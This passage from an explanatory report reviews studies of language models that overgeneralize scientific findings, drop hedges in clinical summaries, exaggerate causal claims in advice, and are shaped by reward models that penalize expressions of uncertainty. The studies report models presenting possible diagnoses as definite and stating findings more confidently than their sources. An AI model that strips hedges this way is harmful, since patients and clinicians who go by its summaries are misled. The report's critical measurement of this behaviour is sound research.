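A news item from Peters's university, Utrecht, makes a stronger claim than the study. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the overall figure for LLaMA 3.3 under one of the three requests. It measures how much more often that model's summaries were generalized than the abstracts were, and nobody checked whether the conclusions were accurate.

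### The comparison with expert writers

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the model summaries of the 100 full articles with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new research for clinicians. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries as in the human ones (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30% of the expert summaries were generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the model summaries were too. That is a little over twice as often, though the ratio is easy to misread as "five times as often".

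The figure also averages very different results. The odds ratio was between about 2 and 6.5 in four runs of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include the Claude and LLaMA models.

The experts set a high standard because they were writing for doctors who might act on their summaries, which were not significantly broader than the articles. Press officers and journalists, who write for the public, might have done much worse. The British studies of press releases don't resolve this because they measured exaggeration differently. The models were not told to write for doctors or any other particular audience. The comparison therefore shows that three models wrote more broadly than careful specialists, but not how the models compare with people who write about research for the public.

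### Whether a change of tense matters

Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from past to present tense as broadening a claim, but a writer may make that change only because summaries are usually written in the present tense.

Their own figures show how much the count of broadened summaries depends on tense. They break down the changes by type for the older models, and in all eight combinations of model and request, the number of broadened summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, broadened 41 of the 200 abstracts and changed the tense in 41. The definitions largely explain this, because a generic is always in the present tense and advice usually is.

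Readers may hardly notice the difference between present-tense and past-tense claims. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) showed 101 adults 18 real headlines about health benefits, each in one of three versions. For example, the versions of one headline said that stroke patients "recover" arm use with virtual reality, that they "recovered" it, or that "some" stroke patients recover it. Participants estimated what percentage of the people described would benefit. The average estimate was 54% for the present tense, 55% for the past tense and 50% with "some". The two tenses did not differ significantly on any of the other questions either, including how important the finding was and how many people had taken part in the study.

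However, each reader saw only one version of a headline. Clelland and Haigh describe earlier experiments by DeJesus and colleagues in which tense affected how important a finding seemed only when participants had to choose between two versions of the same summary. Raters who compare two answers to produce preference data might likewise reward the present tense, even if ordinary readers would not notice it.

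### How laypeople, scientists and models interpret generics

Besides tense, another reason to count generics as errors is that a writer can use one on weak evidence and leave the reader with a much stronger belief than the evidence supports. Clelland and Haigh recount an experiment with imaginary creatures called lorches. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them, but participants told that lorches have purple feathers inferred that more than 90% did.

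The answers of around 54% for the health headlines suggest that people interpret generics more cautiously when they know something about the subject. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo, Allaway and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that generics depend more on context than sentences with an explicit quantity do. About 20% of the generics it analysed expressed only weak generalizations.

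In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models interpret the same scientific claims. They recruited 192 laypeople, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also collected 50 sets of responses from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

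The study used 18 one-sentence conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each had a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version (with "might" or "the study suggests that"). Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

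Across all groups, people rated past-tense claims as applying less widely than generics, by 0.36 points, and hedged claims by 0.30 points. They rated past-tense claims only 0.05 points more credible than generics, and hedged claims 0.14 points less credible. The groups rated the generics differently, and the table shows how many points each group's ratings differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely the generic applies | How credible it is |
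|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople interpret generic claims more broadly than the specialists who write them. The faithfulness standard does not account for this difference. If a scientist writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and a model copies the sentence word for word, the copy is coded as error-free, yet a lay reader may apply the claim more broadly than the scientist would.

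Rewriting the sentence in the past tense would not help much. Laypeople still thought past-tense claims applied broadly, only somewhat less so than generics. Psychologists' ratings dropped about half a point more than laypeople's. This fits reasonably well with Clelland and Haigh's result, since they tested only members of the public.

The models' ratings are harder to interpret. Fifty responses from one model are repeated runs of the same system, so they are weak evidence about models in general. Some high ratings may also be justified, since DeepSeek often cited related research and a claim about statins can rest on much more than one study. Both human and model participants might also have rated how broad the sentence sounded instead of how broadly they believed it applied. Finally, a model that rates generics as highly credible may not write them for that reason.

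Peters and colleagues also asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who made a choice, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of 50 responses and "This study suggests" in the other 24. DeepSeek chose "This study suggests" 28 times, the past tense 20 times and the generic twice.

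Both laypeople and experts prefer the wording "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment," but the coding scheme counts it as generalized because "XYZ is an effective treatment" is in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee's examples of overgeneralization include LLaMA 3.3's statement that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing blood clots after joint surgery. A developer who trained a model to minimize their count would teach it to avoid the preferred wording. It would be safer to check each generic statement against the source and count it as an error only if it drops a limit that matters.

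### Whether a broader claim is a mistake

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study treats every departure from the wording of an abstract as a mistake. Abstracts are cautious by convention, while the discussion sections of the same papers routinely interpret and extend the results. Readers may expect a summary to do some of this too. Grawitch argues that the study shows that models make the language of abstracts less cautious, but not which of these changes are unreasonable.

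The comparison with full articles answers part of this objection. The models' summaries were still much more likely to be generalized than the articles themselves (odds ratio 6.72), so unusually cautious abstracts cannot be the whole explanation. The rest of the objection stands because the coding records only that a claim became broader, which by itself is weak evidence of how much harm the change does.

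The harm from overgeneralization varies, and in one of the paper's examples it is small. An abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the strength of the claim, so most readers would learn the same thing from both versions.

The other abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That summary leaves out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim about safety that the quoted conclusion did not make. It could mislead a doctor, but it adds one to the count, just as the other summary does.

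### Newer models

All of these summaries date from March 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced the models that wrote them. Nobody appears to have published a replication on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three original requests on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's paper as the source, and did not reliably see the same generalizations. Grawitch acknowledges that a test on one paper is only anecdotal.

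*CalBrief* (2026) tests whether models state the strength and scope of the evidence correctly when they draw conclusions from a set of AI research papers. It covers 16 sets of papers and 96 conclusions. Models that received explicit rules for matching their claims to the evidence became consistently too cautious, so newer models can also err toward caution. But the task and labels differ too much from Peters and Chin-Yee's to show whether overgeneralization has become rarer.

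A replication would require coding thousands of summaries. A model could do the coding, but it might miss the errors it was supposed to count. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well models turn research into policy briefs, models that checked claims against a paper often marked overstated claims as fully supported. People would therefore need to recode a sample of the model's work.

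## Measuring lost hedges and strengthened causal claims

Peters and Chin-Yee's coding cannot catch the error in "Among 412 older Danes, coffee improved memory". To catch it, a developer has to compare how certain the source and the summary sound and how strong a causal claim each makes. The newest automated measure of certainty can show a pattern across hundreds of rewrites but is too unreliable to judge a single sentence. The published automated tools for causal claims are weaker and do worst on changes such as "may protect" to "protects".

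### Comparing the certainty of two texts

Belem and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether the source sentence or the rewritten one presents the main finding more confidently. They label the sentences only "Text A" and "Text B". The model writes out its reasoning, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".

The judge model compares every pair twice, once in each order, because a text's position may affect the result. If it rates the same text as more certain both times but more strongly in one order, the weaker rating counts. If it picks a different text each time, the pair counts as a tie. Each pair gets a score from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

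The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero score. It counts both inflation, where a rewrite sounds more certain than its source, and deflation, where it sounds less certain. If a model rewrites 100 findings and makes 40 sound more certain and 20 less certain, its distortion rate is 60% and its ratio of inflation to deflation is 2. A model that inflated 30 findings and deflated 30 would have the same distortion rate but a ratio of 1, so the rate alone can't show whether a model inflates certainty more often than it deflates it.

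### Why older classifiers miss added certainty

Earlier classifiers score each text's certainty separately. Researchers built them by fine-tuning small language models on sentences people had rated for certainty. To test them, Belem and colleagues had two large models raise or lower the certainty of 400 scientific findings while changing as few words as possible.

The classifiers detected lowered certainty but mostly missed raised certainty. One scored a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a disease at 0.997 out of 1. When the wording changed to "strongly support", the score rose only to 0.999. Ordinary scientific sentences already scored so close to the maximum that stronger ones could score almost no higher.

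Direct comparison worked better. In a trial on 100 pairs of each kind, an early version of the judge correctly identified 99 of the weakened sentences and 91 of the strengthened ones. It also flagged a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. Some of those changes may have been real, since it is hard to reword a sentence without shifting its tone even slightly, and the researchers often disagreed about these pairs. Still, a measured distortion rate of 10% or 15% could be mostly noise.

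### Agreement with human readers

Belem and colleagues also compared the judge with 129 people, all with at least an undergraduate degree. Each person rated 20 sentence pairs from a set of 240. Agreement among them was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so people evidently often disagree about which of two similar sentences sounds more certain.

The researchers then checked how well each person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's. The typical person's ratings correlated with that average at 0.34, and the judge's at 0.47. The best older classifier's correlation was about 0.16 lower than the judge's.

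The judge therefore predicts readers' average opinion better than one randomly chosen reader does, though this is an easy standard to meet when readers agree so little. Its random errors will largely cancel out over hundreds of rewrites, but a developer who used it to accept or reject individual sentences would make many mistakes.

### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased both kinds of sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a sentence for *The New York Times* and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients. The table gives the distortion rate for each task, and the ratio of inflation to deflation for each kind of source.

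| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
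| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which one text was "clearly" more certain, the rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The larger figures therefore measure how often a model shifts the tone of a claim, and the smaller ones are more relevant to a developer worried about serious misstatements.

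GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 weakened claims about scientific findings about as often as they strengthened them, and Llama 3.3 mostly weakened the X-ray sentences. But Llama 3.3 was by far the worst model in Peters and Chin-Yee's study of overgeneralization. A model can apply a finding to people outside the original study without expressing more certainty about it, so a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

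We should expect models to make some heavily hedged sentences sound more certain, because those sentences can hardly become more tentative. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the scientific findings that were already among the most certain. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in a sentence about the effects of a single meal.

### The comparison with human-written news

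Belem and colleagues also applied their judge to journalists' sentences about the same scientific findings, taken from real news stories. The distortion rate was 23.9%, compared with 44–75% for the models.

They warn that this is not a controlled comparison. The journalists were not rewriting single sentences in isolation, and they may have had other information about the study and other editorial aims. The selection of material may also have favoured the journalists, because Belem and colleagues kept only findings whose news version closely matched the original in content. This could have removed the loosest human rewrites, while every model rewrite stayed in. The 23.9% is weak evidence that models do worse than journalists, and somewhat better evidence that the models are not just reproducing the average habits of science news.

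### Larger models, repeated rewriting and whole abstracts

Larger models distorted less in some families. In news rewriting, the distortion rate was 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 70%, was only slightly better than the smaller Gemini model.

The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as its smallest version, but mostly in the opposite direction, strengthening 15% of the findings and weakening about 31%. The judge belongs to the same model family, which could bias its ratings, but one of the older classifiers also found more weakening than strengthening in GPT-5.4 mini's news sentences. On X-ray sentences, however, GPT-5.4 strengthened 16% and weakened only 3%, so whether a model overstates or understates certainty can depend on the material.

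Repeated paraphrasing increased the distortion in medical text. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion occurred in the first rewrite. For X-ray sentences, the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five, while the share that became weaker stayed roughly flat for all the models. In one case, a sentence about fluid around the lungs went from "could be" to "may be present" and then to "are present". X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so there were more hedges to lose at each step.

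When the models rewrote whole abstracts instead of single sentences, they changed the certainty of a smaller share of claims, but a larger share of those changes were increases. Across 500 abstracts that the models paraphrased or summarized, the judge found a change in 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 had raised and lowered certainty about equally often on single sentences, but on abstracts they raised it more than three times as often as they lowered it. This matters because people usually ask for a summary of an abstract, not of one sentence. But the judge also had to match claims between the two texts, and Belem and colleagues have not validated that version of the judge against human readers.

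### Diagnostic uncertainty in clinical documents

A summary can also leave out a hedged statement entirely, and comparing matched sentences does not count that omission. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) introduces a benchmark that counts omissions separately. It consists of 1,200 clinical documents, including X-ray reports, hospital discharge notes and pathology reports.

A program found 9,184 pairs of a medical condition and a phrase expressing its certainty, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". It sorted the pairs into five levels: certainly absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may"), indeterminate ("unclear") and not asserted ("rule out"), which covers conditions a doctor only plans to check.

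Three models then wrote summaries for other clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Du and colleagues used five measures:

- The target retained rate is the share of conditions that the new text still mentions. The other measures cover only these retained conditions.
- The uncertainty retained rate is the share that kept the same level.
- The certainty assertion rate is the share that lost the phrase altogether and became a definite statement.
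- The partial certainty rate is the share that moved towards certainty without becoming definite.
- The over-hedging rate is the share that became less certain.

With basic instructions, the results were as follows.

| Model and task | Target retained | Uncertainty retained | Became definite | Partly more certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 32.8% | 33.6% | 45.0% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
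| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.3% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 46.5% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48.1% | 37.8% | 42.8% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53.4% | 44.4% | 37.9% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

The four right-hand columns account for 84% to 92% of the retained conditions, so the rates do not add up to 100%.

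The models usually either kept the original level of certainty or dropped the hedge and stated the condition outright. They seldom made smaller adjustments. Every model did worse when writing for patients, who are least able to notice a missing hedge. In Claude Haiku 4.5's patient versions, only about 11% of the original conditions were both included and stated with the right level of certainty. A short text has to omit some details, but it can do so without presenting a possible diagnosis as definite.

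These rates are only a rough measure of lost hedges. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the pairs and found that the program had extracted 82% correctly. About a third of all pairs, 3,233, are in the "certainly absent" level and contain no doubt to lose. Dropping the "no" from "no pneumonia" reverses the diagnosis, which is a worse error than losing a hedge, but the averages combine the two. The program looks for listed phrases, so it could also miss doubt that a model had put into everyday words, such as "the doctors aren't sure yet".

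Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, with very different results. Belem and colleagues found that it changed the certainty of only 3.4% of sentences when it rewrote the findings sections of X-ray reports. Their figure is lower partly because they counted every matched sentence, including plain observations such as "The right lung is clear", while Du and colleagues counted only statements with a marked level of certainty. The studies also used different instructions and detection methods. Both found more shifts towards certainty than away from it, and that direction is better established than either percentage.

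### Detecting exaggerated causal claims

Rewording a finding can make it sound more causal without making it sound more certain. "Coffee drinking was clearly associated with better memory" and "Coffee clearly improves memory" express about the same certainty, but only the second describes a causal effect. Programs that check for this kind of change use the scale from no relation to definite cause.

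Wright and Augenstein collected 663 pairs of sentences, one from a paper's abstract and one from the press release about it. Experts had already graded the causal claims, and by their grades 144 releases exaggerated the paper's claim, 113 downplayed it and 406 matched it. Wright and Augenstein set 100 pairs aside for training and tested two kinds of program on the rest. One kind reads both sentences and directly predicts whether the release exaggerates, downplays or matches the paper. The other grades each sentence on the four-step scale and compares the grades.

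Grading the sentences separately worked better, with the best program reaching an F1 score of 61 out of 100, compared with 47 for the best direct prediction. F1 combines the share of a program's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and these scores are averages across the three labels. Part of the advantage may come from the test's design, since the experts' labels also came from comparing two grades. Comparing grades also leaves room for error, because a program can misjudge how much a release changed the strength of a claim and still get the direction right.

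The programs did well on correlational claims. They failed most often when one sentence made a definite causal claim and the other a conditional one, as happens when a writer deletes "may". They also had trouble recognizing that two definite causal claims were equally strong. A developer who relied on such a program would miss many of the changes that matter most to readers, who see a large difference between "may" and "does".

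Sorting single sentences is easier. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) reports an F1 score of 89 for the program Wang and Yu used to count causal claims in abstracts. But the program was trained and tested on the concluding sentences of abstracts, which use a limited set of phrases. The wording of press releases varies more, and a comparison can go wrong if either of its two grades is wrong.

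Large language models might do better than these small programs, but in one test most of their errors came from accepting false claims. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell true causal claims in medicine from false ones, and reports an accuracy of 53% to 82%. Judging whether a claim is true differs from judging whether it matches a source, but anyone who uses a model to look for causal exaggeration should still first check how often it approves a strengthened claim.

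*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for catching exaggeration in the papers themselves. It compares each claim with relevant passages retrieved from the body of the paper and gives the claim an overstatement score. The researchers built it from more than 10,000 claims in machine-learning papers, so it would need new testing before anyone applied it to medicine.

### From headlines to advice

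The headline experiments of 2024 were early tests of causal exaggeration by language models. A small study used 100 abstracts about spurious correlations. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) then repeated the task with 1,000 abstracts and had the model write either as a journalist at a major outlet or as a senior researcher presenting the work on a university website.

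| Model | Causal headlines as journalist | Causal headlines as researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

These figures include hedged causal claims, such as a headline that one thing "might" affect another. The role changed the figures by only a few points, and for Gemini the change was in the wrong direction. A reminder in the abstract that correlation does not imply causation did not reliably reduce causal claims either. GPT-4o-Mini wrote slightly more causal headlines for abstracts with that reminder than for those with causal wording.

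A false assumption by the user had a larger effect. In the earlier study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-4o-Mini's rate of causal headlines rose by 17 points when the user wrongly described the correlation as causal.

These headlines are hard to generalize from because the material was absurd. A model that writes "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" may be continuing a joke, and few readers would believe the headline. The models are also long out of date.

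In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested newer models on more realistic material, using six business scenarios where AI use was correlated with some result but the data could not show that AI caused it. Okumura asked for an academic assessment in one version of each question and practical advice in another. A response counted as cautious if it acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient, gave a specific reason (such as the lack of a control group), and proposed a further check.

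The four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were cautious in 92% to 100% of the academic responses but in only 7% to 18% of the practical ones. When the question asked for concrete recommendations or supporting reasons, one response in 200 was cautious. After a short request to reconsider the causal relationship, the models were cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases.

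The standard was so demanding that a consultant could say AI "may" have raised sales and still fail it, so the low rates do not mean that the other responses all claimed a definite cause. Okumura also tested advice, not the rewriting of research. The result still matters for testing popularizers, because a model that handles causation perfectly in an exam-style question may ignore it when the user wants something useful.

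### What might cause certainty inflation

The evidence is against the idea that models make these errors mainly because they can't identify how certain a statement is. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify single statements from their benchmark, it chose the right level 78% of the time. It had most trouble separating "probable" from "possible", a finer distinction than the one between "possible" and definite, which it often erased when it rewrote documents. The recovery in Okumura's experiment also suggests that the models could identify the problem when someone pointed them towards it.

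Prior belief, which might lead a model to strengthen claims it already accepts and weaken those it doubts, is unlikely to explain much of the pattern. Belem and colleagues asked the models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim and found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between the answers and the changes in certainty. Random word choice is also an unlikely explanation, because inflation persisted when the models always picked their most probable next word.

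Compression plays a part, since hedges take up space and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But news rewriting still increased inflation after Belem and colleagues adjusted for length and similarity of meaning. Even among rewrites within one word of the original length, several models strengthened about 45% to 55% of the findings when they rewrote them as news. Asking for longer summaries would probably prevent some of the inflation, but not most of it.

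Models may instead have learned journalistic habits during pretraining. This fits the higher distortion in news rewriting, where Claude and Gemini often replaced phrases such as "provide evidence that" with "Scientists have discovered". It also fits the lower rates for X-ray reports, which have established ways of expressing doubt. But journalistic habits cannot be the whole explanation, because models also inflated certainty when only paraphrasing.

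The gap between the two fields may be partly due to the instructions rather than to what the models learned. For scientific findings, Belem and colleagues told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which made it harder to keep a hedge unchanged. Their instructions for single X-ray sentences did not include this rule.

Preference training remains a plausible cause of lost hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes work by Ulmer and colleagues in which models tended to favour decisive answers over expressions of doubt. Belem and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Zhou and colleagues, in which models preferred emphatic wording only after training on human feedback and reward models penalized uncertainty. However, that comparison used question answering, where the model expresses its own confidence, while a model rewriting a text only has to keep the doubt already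 expressed in the source.

Preference training does not always make models state scientific findings with more certainty. Developers trained both GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 on preferences, but GPT-5.4 weakened findings more often than it strengthened them, and Llama 3.3 did both equally often.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed evidence. In one example, Claude Haiku was asked to correct only an essay's grammar but deleted the "perhaps" from a sentence about whether America was ready for self-driving cars. But in a separate experiment, people who relied heavily on a model to write about money and happiness were more likely to take neither side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so this may partly reflect differences between them, and a neutral essay can still state its facts too confidently. Still, the increase in neutral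 essays would be surprising if training simply taught models to prefer bold positions.

Belem and colleagues say their study does not establish that training after pretraining is the cause. They tested only finished models, and models from different companies differ in their pretraining text, size and fine-tuning as well as in their preference data. Isolating the effect of preference optimization would require running the same 397 findings through one model just before and just after it.

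## Checking whether the reward penalizes caution

Researchers have used minimal pairs to check how reward models score answers that express self-doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure". Most of the models they tested penalized these answers heavily. No study appears to have tested whether reward models also penalize summaries that use "was associated with" instead of "causes".

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

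The usual way to turn a reward model's scores, written r, into preferences is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give for two answers, A and B, to the same request:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) to the power x. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the bold coffee headline scores 0.4 more than the careful one, the formula predicts that raters will choose it 60% of the time. Training a reward model means adjusting its parameters until these predictions fit raters' actual choices.

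Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model, rather than to reproduce that 60:40 split. The penalty is β (beta), a number the developer chooses, times the average of log(p/q) over the trained model's answers, where p is an answer's probability under the trained model and q is its probability under the reference model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible outcome in a few lines. At the optimum, r − β log(p/q) has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than the others, the model could improve its total by giving that answer slightly more probability. Solving for p gives:

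> p = q × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the odds of the bold headline against the careful one by exp(gap/β). The table shows the result for a gap of 0.4 with two reference models, first one that writes both headlines equally often, then one that writes the careful headline nine times out of ten.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Bold : careful, from 50:50 | Bold : careful, from 10:90 |
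|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 60:40 | 14:86 |
| 0.4 | 2.72 | 73:27 | 23:77 |
| 0.2 | 7.39 | 88:12 | 45:55 |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 98:2 | 86:14 |

At a β of 0.1, a mild preference among raters produces a model that almost always writes the bold headline. Even a reward gap of 0.04, which corresponds to raters splitting 51:49, would produce a 60:40 split in the model's output. Rejection sampling has no β, so if a reward model makes the selection, the highest-scoring output is chosen however small the gap.

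Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A developer who finds a difference in reward between two wordings therefore has to compare it with β before deciding whether it is large.

Real training runs rarely reach this optimum, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and a network may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid, argues that a network with this limitation tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring answers when β is small. A real run can therefore end up on either side of 98:2. The formula is more useful for showing which way the reward pushes than for predicting how often a model will exaggerate.

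### How raters responded to assertive and hedged answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) give some of the earliest evidence that raters favour confident answers. They had several models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic.

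Paid raters then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The raters had missed some factual errors and some places where an answer misrepresented the text it was based on. They missed more of both in assertive answers than in unassertive ones. This is a problem for training on summaries, since a rater who doesn't notice that a summary misrepresents its source can't mark it down for that.

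A separate group rated overall quality, and answers that seemed more assertive tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Raters may reward assertiveness, or better answers may sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also told models to act as if they didn't know the subject, which probably made some answers worse. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, although the researchers excluded them when comparing error rates.

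Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared the chosen and rejected texts in four preference datasets. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. But expressions of strong certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters were biased against doubt but did not favour emphasis, since they preferred plain statements to both.

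A plain statement can still mislead, though. In another of their experiments, 25 people saw the beginnings of answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on them. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model that leaves out its hedges will therefore sound certain to readers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on these data, using questions about capitals and 30 common ways of introducing an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one should win more than 99% of the time. In the human data, hedged texts won only about 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the human choices were between answers that differed in many other ways,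 but it suggests that the reward model turned a weak human preference into a strong one.

Not all preference datasets discourage doubt. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, note that in two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, a language model rates answers partly on honesty. UltraFeedback's definition of honesty includes expressing uncertainty. A bias against doubt found in one dataset may therefore be weaker or absent in another.

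### Reward models that prefer a direct wrong answer

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking, penalize caution. They used questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...").

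They argue that a reward model able to answer the questions should rank the four possibilities in the following order. The example is invented.

| Ideal rank | Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" |
|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is Canberra. |
| 2 | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra. |
| 3 | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney. |
| 4 | The answer is Sydney. |

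The five reward models often preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one, as they should under this ranking. But they also often made the mistake of preferring "The answer is Sydney" to a hedged answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer (range over four benchmarks) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7–10.0% | 27.1 points |
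| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3–23.9% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 5.6–62.6% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 26.7–38.9% | 9.4 points |

An ideal reward model would never score the direct version of a wrong answer above the hedged version, so the figures in the middle column should be close to 100%. The only figure above 50% came from the AllenAI model on the PlausibleQA benchmark. The last column shows how much less often a model scored the correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged. The average drop was 22.6 percentage points.

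The preference for direct answers hardly depended on whether the reward model could tell correct answers from wrong ones. Skywork's Llama 8B, the top-ranked model, preferred the direct version of the correct answer at least 93% of the time on every benchmark when it could make that distinction, and at least 87% of the time when it could not. Training a language model with such a reward would teach it to stop expressing uncertainty, whether or not the uncertainty was justified.

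Of the five models, Zhou and colleagues had tested only DeBERTa, which had the smallest penalty. DeBERTa often did little better than chance, so its accuracy had less room to fall, and its smaller penalty doesn't necessarily mean that the bias has grown since then.

Fein and colleagues did not train any language models on these rewards. They tested only questions with a definite answer and only open reward models, while most of those behind commercial chatbots are private. They could reduce the bias by editing the reward models, which is one option for limiting distortion.

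### Vagueness, jargon and flattery

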